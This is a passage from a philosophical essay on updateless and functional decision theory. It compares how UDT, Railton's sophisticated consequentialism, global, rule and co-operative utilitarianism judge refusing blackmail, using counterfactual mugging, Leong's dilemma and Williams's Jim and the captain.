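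This restates Schwarz's case for paying the blackmailer in more general terms. The case is stronger against a blackmail victim who refuses to pay than against the agent with the urn. The victim is certain to lose $999,000 more than she had to, while the agent's risky option has an excellent chance of making her richer.

### Whether updateless agents should give up expected utility

Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on the foundations of decision theory, drew a much more radical conclusion in a LessWrong comment in December 2022. He thinks that the discovery of updatelessness should have made people realise that "all of utility theory is wrong", and that they failed to notice. According to him, every argument for expected utility that he knows of assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possible worlds in which she would have observed something else. An updateless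 agent still cares about them.

Kendiukhov cites this comment in his case against the independence axiom. He thinks the habit Garrabrant describes is formally the same as evaluating a lottery branch by branch, as the axiom requires. An updateless agent evaluates a whole policy at once, so what she wants to do if a coin lands heads can depend on what she would do if it landed tails.

Garrabrant is right that separability is important to these arguments, at least to Hammond's. But a doubtful premise doesn't make an argument's conclusion false. Under UDT as Dai presented it, agents should maximize expected utility, and one of Kendiukhov's readers points out that these agents can satisfy independence when they choose between policies. They seem to violate it only when someone looks at their acts one at a time.

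Counterfactual mugging shows how this appearance arises. Before the toss, the agent prefers the policy of paying, but once the coin lands heads, she would be better off keeping her $100. This resembles the reversal in the urn example, but the independence axiom doesn't apply here. It concerns two lotteries that share the same C, whereas these two policies differ on tails, which is worth $10,000 to someone who would pay and nothing to someone who wouldn't. Her preference for paying is an ordinary case of maximizing expected utility.

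Kendiukhov concedes that an updateless agent's preferences between policies could satisfy the independence axiom, but maintains that the axiom still fails for the individual choices to which economists and financial advisers apply it. He also distinguishes the question of how likely each outcome is under a given option from the question of how an agent should value a given set of chances. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about the first question, and independence concerns the second. His distinction therefore allows someone to refuse blackmail for UDT's reasons and still value chances by expected utility.

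Dai's position is less settled than Garrabrant's or Kendiukhov's. In a comment on the post, Dai says that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Dai had argued in an earlier post that the axiom fails for uncertainty about which of several copies one is. This seems plausible, since all the copies exist, and what one of them gets may affect what the agent wants for another. But when writing up UDT two months later, Dai still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, calling it a "temporary placeholder". Dai believes the problem is still open.

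Kendiukhov also appeals to ergodicity economics, the physicist Ole Peters's programme for judging a series of bets by how fast one person's wealth grows over time. Suppose an agent bets repeatedly on a fair coin, gaining 50% of her stake on heads and losing 40% of it on tails. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But a win and a loss leave her with 90% of what she had (1.5 × 0.6), so if she plays long enough she will almost certainly be ruined. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, a win and a loss leave her with about 101% (1.125 × 0.9), and she will almost certainly grow rich.

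This is a good reason not to maximize average wealth, but not to reject independence. Someone who maximizes the expected *logarithm* of her wealth makes the same bets and satisfies independence. Kendiukhov replies that the two agents differ when bets add or subtract fixed sums, because his agent then ignores risk while the logarithmic agent remains cautious. A critic answers that the agents would hardly differ over small bets, and that it would be reckless to ignore the risk of losing half of one's wealth. Another critic says that Kendiukhov never gives a case in which the agent keeps to a plan that she would reject if she reconsidered it partway through. Without such a case, the example does not bear on separability.

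### The refined counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can say that she would gain nothing by paying, since the coin has already landed heads. Leong (2026), in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, tries to block this reply with a case in which ignoring the outcome that didn't happen seems to hurt the agent however the coin lands. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. He then predicts what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. He tells her how the coin landed, explains all the rules and asks her for $1. After she decides, he opens the envelope. If he predicted that she would not have paid, he does $1 million of damage to her.

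| Policy | Loss if the coin lands heads | Loss if the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1 | $1 |
| Never pay | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pay only after heads | $1,000,001 | Nothing |
| Pay only after tails | Nothing | $1,000,001 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. The envelope contains a prediction about what she would have done after tails. Her decision now cannot change that prediction, so keeping the dollar seems to leave her a dollar better off whatever the prediction is. She would reason the same way after tails, so she never pays, and loses $1 million whichever way the coin lands.

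A reader replied that he didn't care about the other branch, because the version of him who got the other result doesn't exist. Another reader pointed out that the prediction does exist. Omega has it in an envelope, and will have correctly predicted that someone who reasons this way would not have paid.

This reply also shows why the case is weak evidence against separability. The agent does not yet know what is in the envelope, and the damage is still to come. Even considering only what may happen from now on, she can have a reason to pay if she reasons evidentially. If she thinks she would probably have made the same choice after tails, paying is good news about what is in the envelope. Under EDT, she should pay if paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one in a million. Kendiukhov similarly told Leong that the case most directly challenges causal decision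 theory, because it depends on a correlation that Omega's prediction creates.

Leong's case could be changed to remove this evidential reason. Suppose the agent already knows that she would have refused after tails. Paying after heads then gives her no new evidence about the envelope, so a follower of EDT keeps the dollar. An agent who also considers the tails branch might still pay, because her paying after heads would have spared her $1 million if the coin had landed tails. But she now loses $1,000,001 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. This version does test separability, but ignoring the tails branch no longer hurts her, so the case is no more persuasive than counterfactual mugging.

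One reader called Omega's demand extortion, and said this mattered to anyone who thinks we should refuse extortion but accept bribes. Leong asked readers to assume that nobody would ever know and that the agent could not discourage Omega. A follower of UDT then has no reason to refuse, because Omega makes the demand whatever her policy is. She therefore gives Omega $1 but refuses the demand in the blackmailer's letter. A follower of CDT does the opposite.

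### Drawing the blackmail letter as a tree

In the urn example, the agent has an 11% chance of drawing a white ball whatever she would do afterwards. In all the decision trees that Hammond and Gustafsson use, the probabilities of chance events are likewise independent of the agent's later choices. In mechanical blackmail, the chance of a letter does depend on what the victim would do on receiving it, because the blackmailer predicts her response.

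If letters came at random to 0.09% of people, a policy of paying would lose 90 cents on average and a policy of refusing would lose $900. Paying would be best both before and after the letter arrived. But the blackmailer who predicts and sometimes makes mistakes sends a letter to every payer and only 0.09% of refusers, so refusing is the better policy. The branch that leads to the letter therefore needs a different probability for each policy.

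One could try to fix the tree by adding the blackmailer's forecast as an earlier chance event. If *f* is the probability that she forecasts payment, the expected loss is $1,000 × *f* from paying and $1,000,000 × *f* from refusing, so paying is better whenever *f* is above zero. But this assumes that *f* is the same for both policies, which defenders of refusal deny. The tree could instead begin with a choice between becoming a payer and becoming a refuser, each with its own chance of a letter. If the target can't change her mind later, this describes someone who has had her bank block transfers. If she can, the chance of a letter again depends on what she would do when it came.

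In any tree with fixed probabilities, the plan with the highest expected utility already includes the best choice at every point the agent might reach. A follower of UDT who maximizes expected utility can therefore satisfy separability in all the trees Hammond considers. She violates separability only when someone's forecast of her choice affects whether she will face that choice, so Hammond's result doesn't show that refusers are inconsistent.

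A defender could go further and claim that the victim doesn't violate separability even then. If she might be one of the blackmailer's simulations, refusing could still prevent the real letter. Fiona, who follows FDT, might say that not getting a letter is still possible in the relevant sense even while she holds one. But if "still possible" includes not getting a letter she knows she has received, the principle excludes very little. It is simpler to admit that a victim who is sure she is real violates separability when she refuses, and that she is not a consequentialist in the decision theorist's sense.

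Whether this is a mistake depends on what reason there is to accept separability outside Hammond's trees. Within those trees, an agent who maximizes expected utility loses nothing by satisfying separability. Against this blackmailer, satisfying it costs her $100 on average, as judged before she knows whether she will get a letter, but saves her $999,000 if one comes.

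## What a sophisticated consequentialism would require

The victim of mechanical blackmail only wants to protect her money and her secret. A blackmailer can also put pressure on someone with moral aims by threatening other people. *Another Look at Moral Blackmail* (1984) describes the typical case, in which one person tells another that unless she does something that would otherwise be immoral, he will do something at least as bad. He doesn't need any power over her, because if she wants the best results for everyone, he can threaten anyone.

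### Jim and the captain

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the captain will release the other nineteen. If he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty as planned.

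Williams thinks that a utilitarian who tells Jim to shoot is "probably right", but that nobody can establish this just by counting deaths. Counting ignores the difference between Jim killing someone and someone else killing people because of what Jim does. More generally, Williams complains that utilitarianism requires a person to drop his deepest commitments whenever the totals go against them, even though other people's projects partly determine those totals. This turns the person into "a channel" between everyone's projects and the best overall result. Williams's complaint is about integrity, but it also suggests how to manipulate a utilitarian, since anyone who knows how the utilitarian responds to other people's projects can choose their own projects to influence what the utilitarian does.

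Williams's captain is making Jim an offer, not blackmailing him, because he would have shot the villagers if Jim had never arrived. A policy of refusing would therefore save nobody. To turn the case into blackmail, suppose that the captain would otherwise leave the villagers alone, but wants a respected foreigner to share his guilt and so keep quiet about his other crimes. He studies Jim's reputation and takes twenty hostages only if he expects Jim to shoot one. 1% of the time, he mistakes a refuser for someone who would give in. His men will shoot all the hostages at noon unless Jim has shot one, and nobody will ever make such a demand of Jim again.

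Once the captain has taken hostages, one person dies if Jim gives in and twenty die if he refuses. But before the captain makes his forecast, refusing can be the better policy. If the captain mistakes a refuser for someone who would give in 1% of the time, a policy of refusing leads to 0.2 deaths on average, compared with one death under a policy of giving in. Refusing remains better as long as that error rate is below 5%, which the captain might manage just by knowing Jim well. He need not be a nearly perfect predictor, because the harm is only twenty times the demand, compared with a thousand times in mechanical blackmail.

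An act consequentialist who considers only the choice in front of him will shoot. He may still do so when demands are repeated, even though he could refuse the first to deter the rest. Suppose that the captain can return every month for two years, and that both he and Jim know this. A refusal leads to nineteen extra deaths and each demand it prevents saves one life, so it has to prevent nineteen later demands to break even. In the last nineteen months, too few demands remain for that, so Jim will give in. The captain knows how Jim decides, so he will make those demands whatever Jim has done before. Refusing in the month before these would therefore prevent nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Jim shoots twenty-four people, though the captain would have left everyone alone if he had expected Jim to refuse.

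This argument assumes that the captain is certain how Jim decides. If the captain has some doubt, early refusals might work. But Jim's principles are well known, and whenever he acts on them he confirms what the captain believes.

*Another Look at Moral Blackmail* compares such cases with natural dilemmas, in which someone must do a wrong to prevent an equal or greater natural disaster. The only structural difference it finds is that a blackmail victim has to predict another person's free action rather than natural events. This difference matters a lot when choosing a policy, because a policy of refusing can deter a blackmailer but not a flood. If Jim could save twenty people from a flood only by killing one, refusing would lead to nineteen more deaths each time.

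### A good character that leads to a wrong act

One way for a consequentialist to resist the captain is to have a character that won't let him shoot. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, explains how a consequentialist could approve of such a character. He was answering the complaint that consequentialists make cold friends and spouses because they are always calculating. Subjective consequentialism tells people to work out, at every choice, which act would do the most good, and then to try to do it. Under objective consequentialism, the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good, however the agent decides. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living the life that has the best consequences, but not to any particular way of making decisions. (He need not be a sophisticated chooser, who plans around her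 own later choices.)

Railton compares the sophisticated consequentialist to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. The player learns to love the game for its own sake and wins more often. He hasn't deceived himself, and he would have given up the new attitude if his play had got worse. Similarly, the consequentialist can act out of love or loyalty, as long as he would try to change his way of life if he thought it was doing less good than it could.

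Railton's main example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that the fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would have done more good even counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda to stay home and send the money, and he might then become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. He should therefore have a character that sometimes leads him to do wrong knowingly.

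Jim's refusal fits this pattern. Suppose he has become someone who will not kill an innocent person on demand, which is the best character to have around people like the captain. If the captain makes his rare mistake, Jim refuses and twenty people die. The refusal is wrong by Railton's standard. Jim can't excuse it by saying his character made shooting impossible, because Railton counts an act as available to anyone who would succeed if they tried. The verdict is the moral counterpart of Parfit's rational irrationality.

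Juan does wrong because people have limited control over their feelings. If he could stay devoted to Linda and still send the money whenever that was better, he should. More self-control wouldn't help Jim in the same way, because if he could make an exception once there were hostages, the captain would foresee this and take hostages.

Railton also defines right acts and the best life by actual results, which creates a problem when Jim faces only one captain. If Jim ever has to refuse, his character has led to twenty deaths, when the opposite character would have led to one. Juan's devotion can make up for the lost well on other occasions, but Jim has no other occasions on which his firmness could make up for the deaths. Railton says he could make virtually the same argument with expected results, and he would need to do so here to say that Jim had the right character.

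Jim may also be unable to refuse this captain without also refusing the one in Williams's story, since a horror of killing would make him refuse both. Being a refuser saves 0.8 lives on average against the blackmailer, but leads to nineteen more deaths against Williams's captain. If Jim can't be disposed to refuse one and not the other, he should be a refuser only if he is at least about 24 times as likely to meet a potential blackmailer who forecasts this well as someone making a genuine offer. A follower of UDT avoids this problem if she can tell the two apart, because her policy can treat them differently.

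Two of Railton's footnotes bear on Jim's case, but neither is enough to justify his refusal. In one, Railton allows that a single exceptional act might sometimes completely undermine a good disposition, in which case the exception might not be right. This could justify refusing in a long series of demands, but Jim has no such reason to preserve his disposition because the captain will never return. In the other, Railton points out that an act need not *cause* the good it contributes to, since learning something partly consists in having knowledge. A defender of FDT would need a further argument to count the captain's forecast as a consequence of refusing on these grounds, because the forecast is not part of the refusal in the way that having knowledge is part of learning.

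Williams doubts that a utilitarian can separate the standard for acts from the way people should decide. He argues against Smart that if the right act is the one with the best consequences, then someone who wants to know what to do should ask which act that is. Railton answers by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this wouldn't make consequentialism false, because whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether people should accept it.

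The captain resembles the demon on a smaller scale, since he exploits people who decide by consequences. But each Kantian decision in the demon's world helps avert a punishment, whereas Jim's refusal averts nothing because the captain has already taken the hostages.

### Judging acts and characters separately

Global consequentialism, which Philip Pettit and Michael Smith named in a 2000 essay, applies the same test directly to everything. The right act, motive, character or decision procedure is the one with the best consequences. Since each is judged separately, the right character can produce a wrong act, as it would if Jim should be a refuser but should also shoot.

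MacAskill's proposal at the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has the same structure. He defines "global expected utility theory" as the view that, for any kind of thing we can evaluate, the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. He favours Global CDT, a version that calculates expected utility as CDT does. On this view, betraying the other prisoner can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, although the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He thinks the same about blackmail. His theory covers whatever an agent wants, while Pettit and Smith's is about what is good, but this makes little difference for someone with Jim's impartial aims.

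He also compares this with morality. Someone who keeps promises, tells the truth and stands by friends without analysing each decision will do more good than someone who applies the consequentialist standard every time. MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases, because nothing in them is both rational and irrational.

These verdicts don't contradict each other, but Jim can't satisfy both. If he has the best character, he will refuse to shoot, even though shooting is still the right act. Which character is best also depends on when it is evaluated. Before the forecast, being a refuser has the best effects. By noon it can only do harm, so Global CDT implies that the best character for Jim from then on is one that gives in. If he could change then, and the captain could foresee it, he would lose his protection.

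If the captain relies on records from before Jim had any influence over his own character, Jim never has a reason under Global CDT to become a refuser in order to influence the captain. Similarly, the trading program in the retro blackmail case has no reason under CDT to rewrite itself.

### Following the best rule

Rule consequentialists can say that the refusal itself is right. On Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. MacAskill describes this as a direct theory of rules and an indirect theory of acts, since it judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. The right act therefore need not have the best consequences. He mentions such a view as another way to capture some of the spirit of FDT, though he finds Global CDT more promising.

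A rule against killing innocent people to satisfy a blackmailer would probably be among the best rules. If nearly everyone accepted it, captains would have little to gain by taking hostages. But Hooker's rules also include one that requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. Jim should shoot if nineteen extra deaths count as a disaster, and if they don't, the captain can take two hundred hostages next time. Gauthier's exception for apocalyptic threats has the same weakness, since a blackmailer can escalate until the threat qualifies.

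Smart thought it was "rule-worship" to keep a moral rule when one can see that breaking it would have the best consequences all round. He regarded such rules as rules of thumb, useful mainly for saving time. Williams compares this to how a company handles gas bills. Stopping the process to examine one bill may cost more than letting a mistake through, but once someone has stopped and found the mistake, there is no reason to ignore it. Jim has already examined his case, and he knows that nineteen more people will die if he follows the rule.

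The charge also applies to UDT, because a follower who refuses knows that breaking her policy would save nineteen people. She can answer that the policy works because the captain forecasts what she will do. It was never meant to save time, so it still has a purpose after she has looked closely at the case. Williams makes a related point when he says that the value of having a rule includes the value of the many other things people do because the rule exists, as well as the value of the acts that obey it. Blackmail is an extreme example, because all the benefit of Jim's policy comes from the captain leaving villagers alone, and twenty people die whenever Jim has to follow it.

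This explains why it is good to have the policy, but not why Jim should follow it after the captain has acted. Anyone who thinks the agent in Bomb should take the safe box will call both her and Jim rule-worshippers if they follow their policies.

Rule consequentialism may also collapse into act consequentialism. Whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a rule with an exception for that case seems better. If one adds every such exception, the rule permits exactly what act consequentialism permits. Hooker can reply that very complicated rules are hard to teach, and that people wouldn't trust anyone who followed them. That reply depends on human limitations, which an ideal agent would not have.

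Followers of UDT instead argue that "refuse unless the captain has actually taken hostages" is just the policy of giving in, and the captain will forecast that the agent will give in. The exception makes the policy worse, even for an agent who could follow rules of any length. UDT does reduce to an ordinary calculation of expected results when nobody forecasts the agent's choices, as in the flood case, but this is harmless there.

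Railton also objects that rule consequentialism could require people to follow the best rules even when others don't accept them and the results are devastating. Suppose the captain has learned that nearly every visitor gives in, so he has stopped making forecasts and threatens them all. The rule that would be best if everyone accepted it may still require Jim to refuse, even though nineteen more people would die than if he gave in. A follower of UDT who knew this about the captain would give in, just as she would pay a parking fine.

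### Regan's test

Following the best rule can lead to disaster when other people don't follow it. But people can also do badly as a group when each of them does what is best given what the others do. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) looks for a theory that avoids both problems. In its main example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers measure how good the world will be overall.

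| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did. The same is true if neither pushes, so both can do exactly what act utilitarianism requires and still end up with 6 instead of 10. It may be true that both should push, but act utilitarianism doesn't imply it, because it requires Whiff not to push if Poof, for any reason, doesn't.

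Regan thinks a consequentialist theory should guarantee that anyone who follows it does as much good as possible in the circumstances, and that the best possible result comes about if everyone follows it. He combines these requirements in a stronger one called adaptability. It requires that the people who follow the theory, however many there are, together produce the best results they can, given how everyone else behaves.

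He then proves that no theory can meet this test if its requirements concern only acts, such as pushing or not pushing. Suppose that such a theory guarantees that each follower acts for the best in the circumstances, and that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Given that Poof doesn't push, not pushing is the only act the theory can permit Whiff. Since its requirements concern only acts, Whiff has satisfied it, and by the same reasoning so has Poof. But they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory doesn't guarantee the best result when everyone follows it.

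To pass the test, a theory has to require something besides the act. Under Regan's theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first identifies everyone else who is willing and able to co-operate, then does her part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If Poof isn't co-operating and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. If both are co-operators, they recognise each other and push.

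A reader of a LessWrong post about Regan's book, *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, suggested that timeless decision theory and UDT escape his proof. They do, because they also require a particular way of deciding. Two copies of the same updateless program will both push if they know that they are copies. But updateless agents can still fail the test. If two of them run different programs and each is confident that the other won't push, neither will push, because each follows the policy that is best by its own beliefs, and they will end up with 6.

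Another commenter objected to judging a theory by people who merely happen to do what it recommends. When other people form expectations about an agent, they respond to how she decides, so a theory should be judged by those who use it. The post's writer agreed that the difference between following a theory and conforming to it matters, and said he had wanted to highlight it in Regan's work.

Regan's problem can also arise in moral blackmail. Suppose the captain takes twenty hostages in each of two towns and makes his usual demand of two visitors, who can't communicate. He is also planning raids that will kill another sixty people, and will cancel them only if both visitors refuse. The table shows the total deaths.

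| | Second visitor refuses | Second visitor gives in |
|---|---|---|
| First visitor refuses | 40 | 81 |
| First visitor gives in | 81 | 62 |

If both visitors are act consequentialists, they may both give in, and each will have done the right thing given what the other did. Two co-operative utilitarians who recognised each other would both refuse and save 22 lives. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues that act utilitarianism wrongly treats moral guidance as a matter of reacting to the world as we find it. Other people's beliefs about what they ought to do help to determine what they will do, and so which options each of us has. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should recognise "team-reasons", which concern what a group could achieve together, as no less fundamental than individual reasons.

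None of this helps Jim when he faces the captain alone. The captain is not a co-operator, so under Regan's theory Jim must take the captain's behaviour as given. A theory passes Regan's test only if it guarantees that a lone follower does what is best in the circumstances, which here is to shoot one hostage to save nineteen. UDT fails the test because its followers refuse to shoot.

Regan also deliberately limits his test to the results of the acts that people choose, leaving out any other effects of the way of deciding that a theory requires. He argues that this omission does little to weaken the case for his theory. In blackmail, however, the captain studies how the victim decides, and this determines whether he takes hostages. A theory can therefore pass Regan's test and still make its followers easy to coerce.

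### Whether Jim's refusal is right

If Jim cares equally about everyone and the captain forecasts as described, the views give these answers:

| View | Does Jim refuse? | Is refusing right once there are hostages? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective consequentialism | No | No |
| Railton's view | Yes, if he has the best character | No |
| Global consequentialism | Yes, if he has the best character | No |
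| Rule consequentialism | Yes, unless he must prevent a disaster | Yes, with the same exception |
| Co-operative utilitarianism | No | No |
| UDT, used as a standard for acts | Yes | Yes |

Railton and a consequentialist who uses UDT could agree about the number of deaths, the captain's accuracy, the character Jim should have had and what he will do at noon. They could also agree not to blame him, since Railton treats blame as a separate matter. They disagree about what to compare with the refusal. Railton would compare it with shooting one of the hostages now in front of Jim, so refusing is wrong because nineteen more people die. Under UDT, Jim compares the two policies using the beliefs he had before the captain did anything, so refusing is right because it saves an expected 0.8 lives.

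Railton has to accept that people with the best possible character will sometimes knowingly do something terribly wrong. If Jim lost his nerve at the last moment and shot a hostage, he would have done the right thing. Believing the theory could also be dangerous for someone who cares a great deal about acting rightly. If Jim's belief that he ought to shoot might move him to do it, the captain has a reason to take hostages. Something else, such as a horror of killing, has to move Jim more strongly, or else he must not believe the theory. Railton's reply to the demon shows that he could accept this, but it means Jim is safe from the captain only if his beliefs about right and wrong don't fully govern what he does.

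A follower of UDT has to say that it is right to let nineteen more people die when this will not protect anyone. She can point out that the hostages themselves were safer because Jim was a refuser. Suppose the captain would always have chosen the same twenty villagers, and Jim, if he gave in, would have picked his victim at random. Before the forecast, each villager had a 1% chance of dying if Jim was a refuser and a 5% chance if he was not, so they would all have wanted him to be one. But by noon each of them is certain to die if he refuses and still has only a 5% chance of dying if he shoots. They would now beg him to shoot, but under UDT he should do what they would have wanted earlier. This is harder to accept than refusal in mechanical blackmail, where the person who refuses is the one harmed by it.

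The two sides could avoid the disagreement by using UDT only to make decisions and keeping Railton's standard for judging acts. Jim would then follow UDT and refuse, and his refusal would be a wrong act that came from the best way of deciding. Some supporters of FDT may be content with this, if MacAskill is right about what they are really evaluating. But they would have to give up the claim that the refusal is correct, and their view would then have the same drawbacks as Railton's.
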